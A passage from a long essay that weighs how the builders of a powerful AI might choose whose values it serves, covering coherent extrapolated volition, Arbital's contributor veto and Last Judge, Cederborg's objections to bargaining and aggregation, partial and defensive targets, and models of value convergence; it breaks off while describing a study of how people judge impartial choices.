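The result also depends on how the designers define extrapolation. Yudkowsky points out that a program could replace Fred with a potted plant and read his wishes from the movement of its leaves, and its designers could still call that extrapolation. Even sensible definitions might lead to different futures, each of which looks best by its own standards. He doesn't mind this, as long as we end up somewhere nice to live. But each future might be nearly worthless by the others' standards, and then the designers' choice of definition would determine which view of value shaped the future.

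People's present preferences can also be inconsistent. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could offer her all three, give her the one she would enjoy most, or explain the inconsistency and ask again. These are all reasonable ways to help her, but they may lead to different results, and the difference matters much more when the decision is what to do with a galaxy.

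A commenter on Arbital mentions another objection, that an idealised adviser might find her original self so limited that she would recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time, so that she would see the original as misinformed but not hopeless. That might work, but the designers would have to set this limit before consulting anyone's extrapolated wishes.

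They could instead try several definitions until one produced agreement. Yudkowsky permits a small search, provided it looks only for agreement and somebody checks that the answer makes sense. A long search would be dangerous because, as Arbital warns, the definition that finally passed after a dozen attempts would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

### Cruelty to beings outside the count

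Even if extrapolated people agree, they may agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky's reason for optimism is that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other conflict, whereas those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other. But hatred cancels out only when it is mutual, so if many groups hate the same small minority, their wishes also reinforce each other. People can also exploit beings they don't hate.

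Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people would care about niceness after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote for their own torment, but they might let anyone do whatever they liked with a computer, including creating and torturing conscious beings. Those beings don't exist yet, so they have no say. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility, but he refused to build in rights that would prevent it because he expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

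His original rule required less agreement to block something than to bring it about, which might have helped the 20% stop this. But while writing the essay, he came to doubt that the starting procedure should include such rules, because they could make the procedure too hard to improve.

He did allow the programmers an off switch. They could appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome before the machine acted. If the judge rejected it, they could try another definition, up to about three in total. Choosing among three options gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

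The arrangement has its own risks, which Arbital illustrates with the Greeks. If they had looked at the outcome, they might have rejected it for its lack of glorious deaths, but if they hadn't looked, they could have missed a fault that turned the world into paperclips. One suggestion is to let a single volunteer look and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room rigged to explode if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome.

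Arbital has a harsher version of the 80% case, called the "selfish bastards" problem. In it, 90% of people would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them, and would gain so much from ruling over them that their preference would outweigh even strong opposition from the minority. The machine's builders belong to that minority. They can't accept the result for the sake of fairness, because it is unfair to the artificial people. They wouldn't betray supporters by refusing, since the 90% never supported the project. They also wouldn't consider the result wiser than their own judgment.

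### The contributors' check

Arbital proposes a procedure for this case:

1. The machine extrapolates and combines everyone's wishes.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can accept or reject the first result but can't amend it.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
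4. The contributors accept or reject this fallback. If they reject it, the machine shuts down and the designers think again.

The procedure can end in only three ways, so the contributors get at most the 1.6 bits of influence that Yudkowsky allowed the programmers.

In the first step, the machine must remove any concern the people it models have about the coming check. Otherwise they might adjust their wishes to pass it, and the contributors would influence the content of the result as well as being able to veto it. In the second step, the machine must remove the contributors' thoughts about whether the fallback would suit them better, so that they consider only whether the first result is too horrible to allow. Both steps assume that the machine can delete one part of a person's reasoning without distorting the rest.

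The check also depends on the contributors' extrapolated wishes being better than everyone else's on the point at issue. The example guarantees this by putting the builders in the decent minority, but real contributors might like the idea of owning artificial people too. Because the machine weights contributors by how much they contributed, a few large funders could decide the vote. The check also won't catch a wrong that everyone, including the contributors, would still overlook after extrapolation.

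The fallback depends on who counts as "other people". Someone might respect the wishes of every living human, even if she had unchecked power, and still see nothing wrong with hurting artificial minds. If "other people" means only humans, the fallback still includes her views, and the outcome may allow that cruelty. If it also means artificial minds, the designers have already decided which beings matter, a decision the target was supposed to make unnecessary.

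Arbital defends the fallback by arguing that anyone it excludes has no grounds for complaint, because if acting unilaterally is acceptable, the builders may unilaterally exclude that person. This is a good reply to a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that the remaining people want a good future.

The final shutdown assumes that the designers will get another chance. Like the shutdown in Bostrom's proposals, it guarantees nothing about what happens next.

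### A minority that wants to harm everyone else

A minority might hope that strong feelings would protect it. Arbital says vegans needn't seize control of the machine to protect animals, because most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals and a small group that cared intensely could outweigh them. This argument relies on a version of the moral parliament, Bostrom's method for dividing influence among moral theories, in which the delegates represent people instead of theories.

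Bargaining delegates need to know what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original scheme, a randomly chosen delegate then becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Set heaven at 1, hell at −100 and nothing at all at 0. If any of the other 99% becomes dictator, everyone in that group gets heaven. Without an agreement, each of them can therefore expect

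0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

This is worse than nothing for everyone else, so they would rather give up all the resources in the universe than risk a random dictator. The 1% can therefore demand everything just for agreeing not to do harm, though whether they get it all depends on the bargaining.

More generally, if a share q of people want to do harm and the harm is H times as bad as heaven is good, the others expect

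(1 − q) − q × H

This is negative when q is above 1/(1 + H). For H = 100 the threshold is 1 in 101, so Yudkowsky's 1% is just above it. The table shows the results for other numbers, assuming the others' benefit is proportional to their share of resources.

| Share who want to do harm | Badness of the harm | What the others expect without a deal | The most they would give up to avoid the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
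| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 2% of resources |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.90 | 10% of resources |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.495 | About half of resources |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | All resources |
| 1% | 1,000 | −9.01 | All resources, and they would also accept some harm |

Comparing the last two rows shows that people gain bargaining power by wanting to do worse things, while someone who wants everyone to live well has no threat to bargain with. In the last row, the others would accept a guaranteed outcome nine times as bad as heaven is good, because the alternative is even worse.

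The problem shrinks if the worst experiences are no more intense than the best, as in the first row. This might be true of artificial minds, if designers could limit how much those minds suffer. People who want a hell might also change their minds after extrapolation, since cruelty often depends on false beliefs. But someone can hold as a basic moral principle that heretics deserve torment, and nobody has shown that more knowledge would always lead people to abandon such a principle.

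Yudkowsky accepted that Cederborg's objection was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. He thought people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't have tried it anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

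### Cederborg's objection to group targets

The designers could choose a different way to combine people's wishes. Cederborg argues that the obvious alternatives also fail.

If a majority decides, 51% of people can do whatever they like to the other 49%, even if they have only a mild preference for hurting them. In ordinary politics the majority would risk a civil war, but a machine powerful enough to carry out their wishes removes that risk.

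If the machine is allowed to make only changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards, it may be unable to do anything, because in a population of billions almost any action will be unacceptable to somebody. For example, a believer might think that any machine that lets heretics go unpunished makes the world worse, while the heretics strongly object to punishment.

The machine could instead add up everyone's scores for each outcome, after rescaling each person's scores to have a standard deviation of 1. This favours people who care about only one outcome. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and Bob gives one of them 1 and all the others 0. His scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so rescaling multiplies them by about √N. If someone else gives half the outcomes one score and the other half a lower score, the two scores are 2 apart after rescaling. If 8 billion such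 people all dislike Bob's favourite outcome, he still outvotes them once √N exceeds 16 billion, which requires about 2.6 × 10²⁰ possible outcomes. A powerful machine could probably distinguish far more than that.

Cederborg thinks these problems have a common source. A group has no wishes of its own until somebody chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, and different rules produce groups that want different things. We shouldn't assume that serving such a group will be good for its members. He compares the group to a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave his body behind. A machine that correctly does what the man wants will kill all his cells.

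Cederborg argues more broadly that no machine that does what a large group wants can give each member a meaningful say over the wishes it adopts about that member. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to stay that way, while everyone else wants the machine to change him. Nobody disagrees about anything else or has any view about personal autonomy. A machine that does what the group wants will therefore change Dave, even though giving him a meaningful say would mean leaving him alone.

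He suggests counting a wish about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or the person would approve of counting it. A wish to torment heretics would then carry no weight. Cederborg thinks some such protection is necessary for safety but far from sufficient. It would also require the designers to define concern for someone's wellbeing, since a fanatic may think punishment saves the heretic's soul. It protects only people in the count, so it wouldn't help the artificial people in the selfish bastards case unless the designers gave them the same protection.

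Cederborg concludes that any target based on what a group wants is extremely dangerous for ordinary individuals. This is too strong as a prediction. Dave's lack of control over what others want for him doesn't show that they want to hurt him, and most people probably wish strangers well. But general goodwill doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a rule for combining wishes may give control to the few people who lack goodwill.

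### Whose wishes count, and how much

The designers also have to choose whose wishes to count. Arbital gives three arguments against including all mammals. First, if we ought to care about mammals, our extrapolated selves will realise this and protect them, whereas including them from the start could be a mistake we can't undo. Second, extrapolated animals might want appalling things. Third, people who don't care about animals might fairly object if others had animals' wishes counted, while animals won't object to being left out.

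Arbital acknowledges that the first two arguments also support counting only the contributors. If the contributors ought to consult everyone else, their extrapolated selves will realise that, and other people's extrapolated wishes might be appalling. So the case for counting all living humans, and only them, rests mostly on the third argument, that everyone alive is a simple group people can settle on without fighting over who rules the world. This choice appeals partly because the builders want to avoid reproach, and Arbital notes that the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't rebuke them for being left out.

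A commenter on Arbital denies that giving equal weight to everyone alive is an obvious choice to settle on, and lists some alternatives people might propose.

| Who proposes it | Whose wishes count |
| --- | --- |
| Alice | Every living person, equally |
| Bob | Every creature whose wishes the machine can plausibly extrapolate, equally |
| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their present influence |
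| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived, equally |
| Evelyn, who has many children | People who would have existed in future generations |

These proposals could lead to very different futures. The dead outnumber the living many times over, so Dennis's proposal would give most of the weight to past generations. Under Bob's proposal, small animals could outweigh humans, depending on which creatures' wishes the machine can extrapolate. Carol's proposal would preserve much of the present distribution of power. The choice of weights wouldn't matter if all extrapolated wishes converged, but the designers would have to choose the weights before knowing whether that would happen.

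The designers could also give more weight to wise and kind people. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes this, because it would disenfranchise everyone else and let the programmers take over the world by defining "wise". He would rather extrapolate everyone towards the people they wish they were. The designers also can't avoid choosing weights by letting extrapolated humanity vote on them, since counting that vote already requires weights.

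The commenter also questions whether equal weights would prevent conflict. To do that, the weights should give each person enough influence to have no reason to fight the project. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, the people best able to obstruct it. This is a strong objection to equal weights as a way to prevent conflict, but it doesn't show that the powerful deserve more influence. Weights based on power would also reward people for acquiring more of it before the machine starts.

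The commenter compares the designers to someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to treat people decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally among everyone alive, or leave everything as it is. People could reasonably object to either choice, so leaving everything as it is isn't neutral.

Many people care about what happens in the rest of the world as well as in their own lives, and their wishes compete for the same resources. The weights may therefore matter even in a very rich future, though the commenter agrees that such wealth could satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives.

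## Partial targets: one's own values or one's group's

A chooser who finds no satisfactory way to count everyone's wishes could tell the machine to extrapolate only her own. There is a serious argument for this, though it sounds like megalomania, and it applies even to someone who cares mostly about other people.

### The argument from one's own values

Suppose someone prefers a target that serves all sentient beings. She would justify that preference by something she values, such as kindness or fairness, because she can judge targets only by her own values. But if those values would survive her reflection, a machine that carried out her extrapolated wishes would also act on them. It would consult everyone if she would want that. As with coherent extrapolated volition, the target wouldn't need an explicit rule about animals or future generations.

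Let U(o) be the value of outcome o by her extrapolated values, and let o* be the feasible outcome with the highest U. Any other target leads to some feasible outcome o, and

U(o*) ≥ U(o)

Judged by a person's own extrapolated values, no target is better than those values. Someone who accepts this may still agree to count everyone's wishes, to win the cooperation of people who could otherwise obstruct the project.

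The inequality is true by definition, so a critic has to attack the choice of U as the measure. One objection is that the chooser judges targets by the values she has now, while U represents values she would have later. If she cares about animals, she objects to cruelty to them, including cruelty she would come to enjoy after a million years of reflection. She would refuse a pill that would make her enjoy it. Using her own values to judge an outcome doesn't commit her to wanting whatever she would eventually value.

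Forethought distinguishes two motives that are easy to confuse. One person wants to help the poor and believes that this is best, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Another wants to do whatever is best, and helps the poor only because she thinks that is best. The first person has a reason to shield her concern for the poor from reflection. The second welcomes reflection, but only as a way to find out what is best, so it would not serve her purpose if it led her to anything else. Neither cares about "whatever I would want on reflection" for its own sake.

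### Whether to trust one's own reflection

The argument is stronger if there is no standard of value beyond what people would want on reflection. Idealizing subjectivism, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it, is the view that what I should value depends on what an idealised version of me would value. On that view, my extrapolated values can't be wrong for me. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith says the view has been something like his best guess, but he doubts it can provide an authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions.

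He names three problems, circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, and our chooser faces all of them. She must decide what counts as an ideal version of herself, and if she uses her present values to do so, that version may inherit their faults. Several versions may seem equally ideal but want different things, which is also a problem for coherent extrapolated volition. And she may be waiting to discover an answer when she has to choose one.

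In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI that reflects on its goals might end up with strange ones. When a belief is false, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but nothing similar corrects a strange goal. Carlsmith asks which part of this explanation doesn't apply to humans.

Carlsmith then follows the worry to an absurd conclusion. If value is so fragile that slightly different values would ruin the future, I can't trust other people with it. I can't trust myself next year either, since I might read a book, fall in love or get indigestion and my values might shift slightly, so the only safe dictator is me, right now. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view and questions its premises. But a chooser who excludes everyone else because value is fragile must explain why she trusts her extrapolated self, who may differ from her more than her neighbours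 do.

Many people wouldn't want to defer to that self anyway. In Forethought's example, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over anyone else. Forethought asks whether you would spend the money as your reflective self advised. That self could try to explain its advice, but Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

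### Favouring people and following one's own values

William Godwin argued that he should save an archbishop from a fire rather than his own mother, and asked what magic there is in the pronoun "my". Favouring "my values" is different from favouring "my mother", because one's values need not favour oneself or one's family. A utilitarian who makes her own values the target gives her own happiness no more weight than anyone else's, while a father who wants his daughter to live as she sees fit, even if she abandons his religion, favours a person over his own values.

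The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bernard Gert's analysis, on which calling someone impartial requires saying towards whom and in what respect. A professor may care equally for her five children and judge all the candidates equally on a hiring committee, but she doesn't look after the candidates as she does her children. Similarly, the utilitarian chooser is impartial about people's happiness but gives no weight to their opinions about what the future should be, even if they would rather have freedom or God than happiness.

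Values that favour one group can also look impartial in form. The encyclopedia gives the example of a racist who sincerely believes that everyone, including the people he despises, ought to accept his views. He passes a weak test of universality because he applies the same standard no matter who is judging. A chooser's sincere belief that her values are right for everyone is therefore weak evidence of how she would treat them.

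The distinction also affects who ends up in conflict. Carlsmith notes that two egoists, Bob and Sally, have opposed aims because Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Even if reflection made their outlooks identical in every other way, they would still compete. Two people who both want the greatest happiness for everyone share an aim, though they may disagree about how to achieve it.

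### How far the defences of partiality reach

Bernard Williams and James Griffin both defend partiality towards people. Williams argues that treating our own projects like anyone else's destroys our integrity and undermines any reason we might have to be committed to morality. Griffin argues that we can't flourish without commitments to particular people and causes, and that we can't switch those commitments on and off at will.

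In *The ethical credentials of partiality* (1997), John Cottingham argues that the impartial standpoint doesn't lead to equal respect for everyone, as its supporters claim. He is answering Thomas Nagel, who holds in *Equality and Partiality* that when I step back from my own life, I see that I'm one person among many, so everyone's life matters and nobody is more important than anyone else. Cottingham imagines Gerard, a talentless football hooligan who wants to get drunk and kick people's heads in. If Gerard walks under a bus, a detached spectator may see no loss, and one who wants humanity to achieve as much as possible might have him enslaved or killed. Any value in his life is easier to see from close up, by considering the relatives who would miss him or what his death means to him.

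Cottingham concludes that goodness "grows from the inside outwards", from the commitments that make particular lives worth living. He calls this outlook autocentric and insists that it isn't egoistic, because devotion to a child or a friend is often altruistic.

The case of Gerard shows that being impartial isn't enough, because the spectator who would enslave him is impartial but has a poor view of what matters. The case doesn't show that Nagel's spectator, who thinks each life matters hugely, is mistaken. Nagel also accepts that we have a personal standpoint, and doubts that we can reconcile it with the impartial one. He thinks modern liberals' egalitarian public values and inegalitarian personal aims don't form an integrated outlook. Cottingham would rather start from the personal standpoint alone and derive fairness from it.

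Cottingham's own limits on partiality suggest that his view would not allow someone to aim the whole future at her own family or nation. He sees nothing wrong with an entrepreneur who makes his nephew a director of the family firm, but a pope who makes his nephew a cardinal is giving away something that isn't his. The pope holds church offices in trust, as a judge holds the power to decide cases. The accessible galaxies are much more like church offices than like a firm the chooser has built up.

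Brian Barry objected that utilitarian impartiality extends to all of life a standard that common sense applies only to judges and bureaucrats in their official roles. Someone who decides everybody's future has that kind of role, so the standard would apply to them. Other philosophers defend partiality through rules that everyone could accept, which leave each person some room for her own projects and relationships. Such a rule could protect a mother from a machine that would replace her son with a happier stranger, but it gives her no claim to the rest of the universe.

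Cottingham concedes that there is no watertight argument for protecting people outside the circle of affection. He relies instead on ordinary benevolence, citing Hume's remark that none of us would tread on another man's gouty toes when we could as easily walk on the pavement. He also thinks that virtues depend on one another, so a concentration camp guard who is affectionate at home lacks the settled feelings that real kindness requires, and his own life is poorer for it. These are reasonable hopes about most people, but Cottingham admits that even careful thinkers can endorse oppression, as Aristotle did when he accepted slavery. In ordinary life, victims and their allies can also resist, but a chooser with unchecked power faces no such resistance.

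### What partial targets miss

The most obvious losers are those outside the group. Amartya Sen uses the term closed impartiality for fairness among the members of a fixed group, and objects that it does little to correct prejudices the members share. A nation could treat every citizen as an equal and still have an economy that depends on the suffering of digital minds. Forethought points out that many past reforms happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day. A target that counts all living humans still excludes others, but a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cares about them.

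Errors the chooser can't see are harder to measure. Extrapolation should remove many factual mistakes, and Forethought thinks such mistakes cause much moral disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. But the chooser may not let reflection go beyond correcting facts. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. If she uses a machine the same way, and rules out any conclusion that conflicts with her faith or her environmentalism, she will get a more sophisticated version of what she already believed.

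Partial targets can also cause conflict. If each group thinks that only its own values will produce a good future, each has a reason to seize control before the others do. Carlsmith compares people who quarrel over whose values should win, despite a common danger, to Cersei in *Game of Thrones*, who stays behind to secure her throne while others fight an invasion that threatens the whole realm.

Rivals can also use threats. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he doesn't value, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. People with better values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, groups could destroy most of the value of the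 future by using even a small fraction of their resources to carry out threats.

Carlsmith observes that people have never shared exactly the same values. We live together partly because checks and balances mean we never find out what each of us would do as dictator. He suspects that much of what looks like a problem about values is really about the balance of power. But having many competing powers isn't enough, since a world divided between agents that want staples and agents that want thumbtacks might be nearly worthless. Agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but he doesn't think they need to rule.

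A commenter on his essay doubts that it is bad for us to share the world with powerful beings who have different values. If it were, the commenter argues, population growth would be bad for each of us too. The commenter would have more relative power on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, but doesn't expect to be better off there. This is a fair point about a world in which people trade with and restrain one another, but it doesn't apply when one of them sets the goal for everything.

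### Whether reflection leads to the same values

These losses would shrink if everyone ended up wanting the same things. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts expected even a global dictator to have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, by working out what is good, coming to want it and mostly achieving it.

This would require wide, accurate and motivating convergence, meaning that under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach the right view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. The sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that we shouldn't expect this. People might agree on a mistaken view, or reach the right one and not act on it.

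The agreement we see today is weak evidence that people share the same final goals. People with very different outlooks all favour health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, they may have little else in common. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, after which one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Classical and negative utilitarians agree about most everyday cases, but classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty universe.

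Some agreement also comes from conformity. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Past moral progress offers little reassurance either. We judge history by the values it gave us, so it would probably look like progress to us whichever way it had gone. If liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, the trend may stop when human labour no longer has economic value. A total utilitarian might not even see steady improvement, because lower fertility has meant fewer people. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. The rise of factory farming since 1900 is also evidence against steady improvement.

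Forethought's main argument has two cases. In the first, there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants. People might all discover the same facts, but those facts could seem strange or require a lot from them. If moral beliefs automatically motivate us, people may avoid learning facts that would call for sacrifices, and if they don't, people may learn those facts and carry on as before. We already avoid lectures about charity, or agree that we should give and then don't.

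If there are no such facts, people start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways, with nothing to make their views converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Carlsmith imagines them splitting into supporters of hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, each of whom might regard the other's universe as almost wasted.

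How bad that split would be depends on how quickly value falls as experiences change, which nobody knows. If value falls slowly, the split would hardly matter. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. Likewise, the differences philosophers imagine may be unlike those real people would end up with. Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do far better than paperclips if they had control of the future. But that is a low bar, and he calls the idea that people would converge after reflection a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis.

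### Reasons to hope for convergence

Better advice might bring people's moral views closer together. Bostrom compares our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to perform, so moral disputes may have lasted only because we are bad at settling them. Superintelligent advisers could correct false beliefs, point out fallacies, and come up with arguments no human has thought of. People would still have to ask for this advice and act on it.

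Wealth might also help. Most selfish wants would take few resources to satisfy compared with what a galaxy holds, so even someone with a weak wish to do good could end up spending most of a vast fortune on it. But today's billionaires give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. Forethought puts that wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, while they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants also have no limit. For example, a person might want ever more copies of himself, or want to collect galaxies.

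Altruists who care about the distant future may save more than other people and so gradually come to own more. But people with a mistaken ideology can also save patiently, and if someone soon determines how the future goes, savings won't have time to accumulate.

We may learn what is good from experience itself. If goodness is a property of some experiences, and having them makes us more likely to recognise it, then very different minds could reach the same view of what is good. Forethought thinks this argument has some merit but shouldn't make us confident. The best experiences might also be available only to minds quite unlike ours.

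MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then settled on 5–10%. He and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between people with different values than in everyone agreeing.

### How convergence changes the cost

A simple model, again invented, shows why the downside of a partial target depends on convergence. Suppose the chooser's ideal future scores c on a rival's view, and the rival's ideal scores c on the chooser's view. If reflection brings their views together, c is close to 1. If it doesn't, c may be close to 0, or negative if each finds the other's ideal worse than extinction.

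Whether she or the rival gets their way, the other misses out on 1 − c. Others therefore lose little from a partial target only when the chooser has little to gain by insisting on it.

Now suppose they fight at even odds, and the fight destroys a share d of the value of whatever the winner builds. Her expected score is (1 − d)(1 + c)/2, while she gets c if she simply lets the rival win. Fighting looks better to her when

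c < (1 − d)/(1 + d)

| Score of the rival's ideal on her view (c) | She lets the rival win | They fight and destroy 20% | They fight and destroy half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Someone who expects different groups' values to converge strongly after reflection should prefer losing to fighting. If they expect no convergence, they may prefer fighting to losing even if the fight destroys half of everything, although a compromise could suit both sides better. Mistaken beliefs about convergence can therefore do damage. If two groups would have agreed after reflection but each believes the other's values are worthless, they may ruin a future that both would have liked.

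Forethought uses a related calculation to argue against seeking personal power. Imagine that nobody's values converge, that you hold a billionth of the world's power, and that the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all of it. Multiplying your power by a hundred would raise that to a millionth. Now imagine broad convergence, with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, achieves 10% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds

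0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

which is also a millionth. Forethought thinks a dedicated person could do better than that, so she should act mostly as if broad convergence is true. It gives less weight to the popular idea that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. Shared human nature seems too weak to pick out such a narrow target, and anything strong enough to do it, such as compelling arguments, might persuade other kinds of minds too.

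The comparison depends on guesses about what one person can achieve, and it describes someone who starts with almost no power. A chooser who can set the target for the whole future already has that power. If nobody's values converge, she could lose nearly everything she values by giving up her own target. Forethought's calculation gives an activist a reason not to pursue power, but it doesn't give this chooser a reason to share hers. Her reason to share it would have to come from fairness or from doubt about her own values.

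## Defensive targets: choosing what no judge will condemn

A chooser might share control of the future only because she doesn't want anyone to condemn her for keeping it. A target she picks for this reason is a defensive target. It may also be the target she thinks best, in which case her motive does no harm. But if the easiest target to defend isn't the one she thinks best, she gives up some expected value to avoid condemnation.

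The judge may exist only in her imagination. She might picture an angry public, historians a thousand years from now, or God, and ask what each would say about her.

### Trading value for less blame

Let V(t) be the value she expects from target t, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Let pⱼ be the chance that judge j ever gets to judge her, and bⱼ(t) how severely that judge would condemn the target, from 0 to 1. Her expected blame is

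B(t) = p₁ × b₁(t) + p₂ × b₂(t) + …

and she picks the target with the highest

V(t) − λ × B(t)

where λ is the amount of value she would give up to avoid one unit of blame.

Suppose she thinks it best to serve all sentient beings. That would take resources from living people and give them to animals and digital minds, so she expects protests.

| Target | Expected value | Blame from living people | Blame from beings who cannot protest |
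| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve all sentient beings | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Carry out the wishes that living people share | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Change as little as possible | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Living people are certain to judge her and the other beings never will, so only the blame from living people affects her choice. With λ = 0.5, the three targets score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.175. She carries out the wishes of living people, although she expects this to be worse than serving all sentient beings. She makes this switch whenever

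λ > (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.25

She would change as little as possible only if λ were above 6. With these numbers, a moderate fear of blame makes her give up a tenth of the feasible value, and only an extreme fear leads her to a very poor target.

The result also depends on who can judge. If the beings who cannot protest were certain to judge her too, her expected blame would be 0.50 for serving all sentient beings, and 0.70 and 0.95 for the other two options. Serving all sentient beings would then have the highest value and the lowest blame, so she would choose it however much she feared condemnation.

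When someone is deeply uncertain about values, the prospect of blame has more effect on which target she chooses. She may have no idea whether serving all sentient beings is worth 0.3 or 0.9, but she can predict fairly well who will be angry tomorrow. If she can't tell which target is better, it isn't irrational to choose the one she expects to be blamed for least. But her target will then reflect the opinions of the people she expects to hear from.

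### Defensive decisions at work

Psychologists have studied this trade-off in offices and hospitals. *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"; Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) calls a decision defensive if a manager deliberately chooses what she thinks is the second-best option for the organisation in order to protect herself. For example, a manager who has already made up her mind may still hire consultants so she can blame them if the plan fails.

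They surveyed 950 managers at all levels of a large German public administration and asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". About 80% of the managers reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more. The average was 2.5, so about a quarter of these decisions were at least partly defensive.

The figures are self-reported. Artinger and colleagues think they are probably too low, because people tend to under-report such behaviour and bosses who feared the answers may not have passed the invitation on to their staff. The figures could also be too high if managers who were unhappy with the organisation were keener to reply. According to the Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019), a press release about the survey, preliminary findings from private companies show even more defensive decisions.

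Most of the managers' examples had little to do with lawsuits. In 35% of the examples, managers were avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% they were giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague in his post to avoid a confrontation, though fairly sure this would harm the team. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months, and staff began looking for other jobs.

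The managers may not have understood their own motives well. About 11% said that people decide defensively out of fear, but they mostly meant their colleagues. None of their examples involved anyone who was especially afraid. Politics came up in 14% of the causes the managers suggested, yet those whose work local politicians directly influence reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. Someone choosing a value target could likewise believe she chose it because it was fair when she chose it because she feared criticism.

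Defensive choices aren't always cautious. Before the financial crisis of 2008, some investors bought assets because everyone else was buying them, even though they thought the assets were overvalued. If everyone around the chooser wants to settle the galaxy as fast as possible, agreeing is the safe choice for her, whatever the risks for everyone else.

*Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 824 US physicians, 93% of whom reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. The cost is uncertain. The paper cites an estimate of 2–3% of US health spending, while Artinger and colleagues cite one of 30%.

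Passing a decision on to someone else is another form of self-protection. Marx-Fleck and colleagues include it in their scale for measuring defensive decisions. They also describe how members of the European Council sometimes decide by consensus because a formal vote would reveal who had disagreed with the majority. A value target that defers to all of humanity could protect its builders in the same way. If the future turns out badly, they can say that everyone chose it, even though the builders decided whose wishes to count and how to combine them.

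### How people judge someone who is impartial

A defensive chooser needs to know which targets people condemn. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) tested how people judge someone who helps several strangers instead of one relative. In one story, Janet can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. In another, Susan can give $2,000 to a charity that provides mosquito nets or to her grandson, whose car needs repairs.

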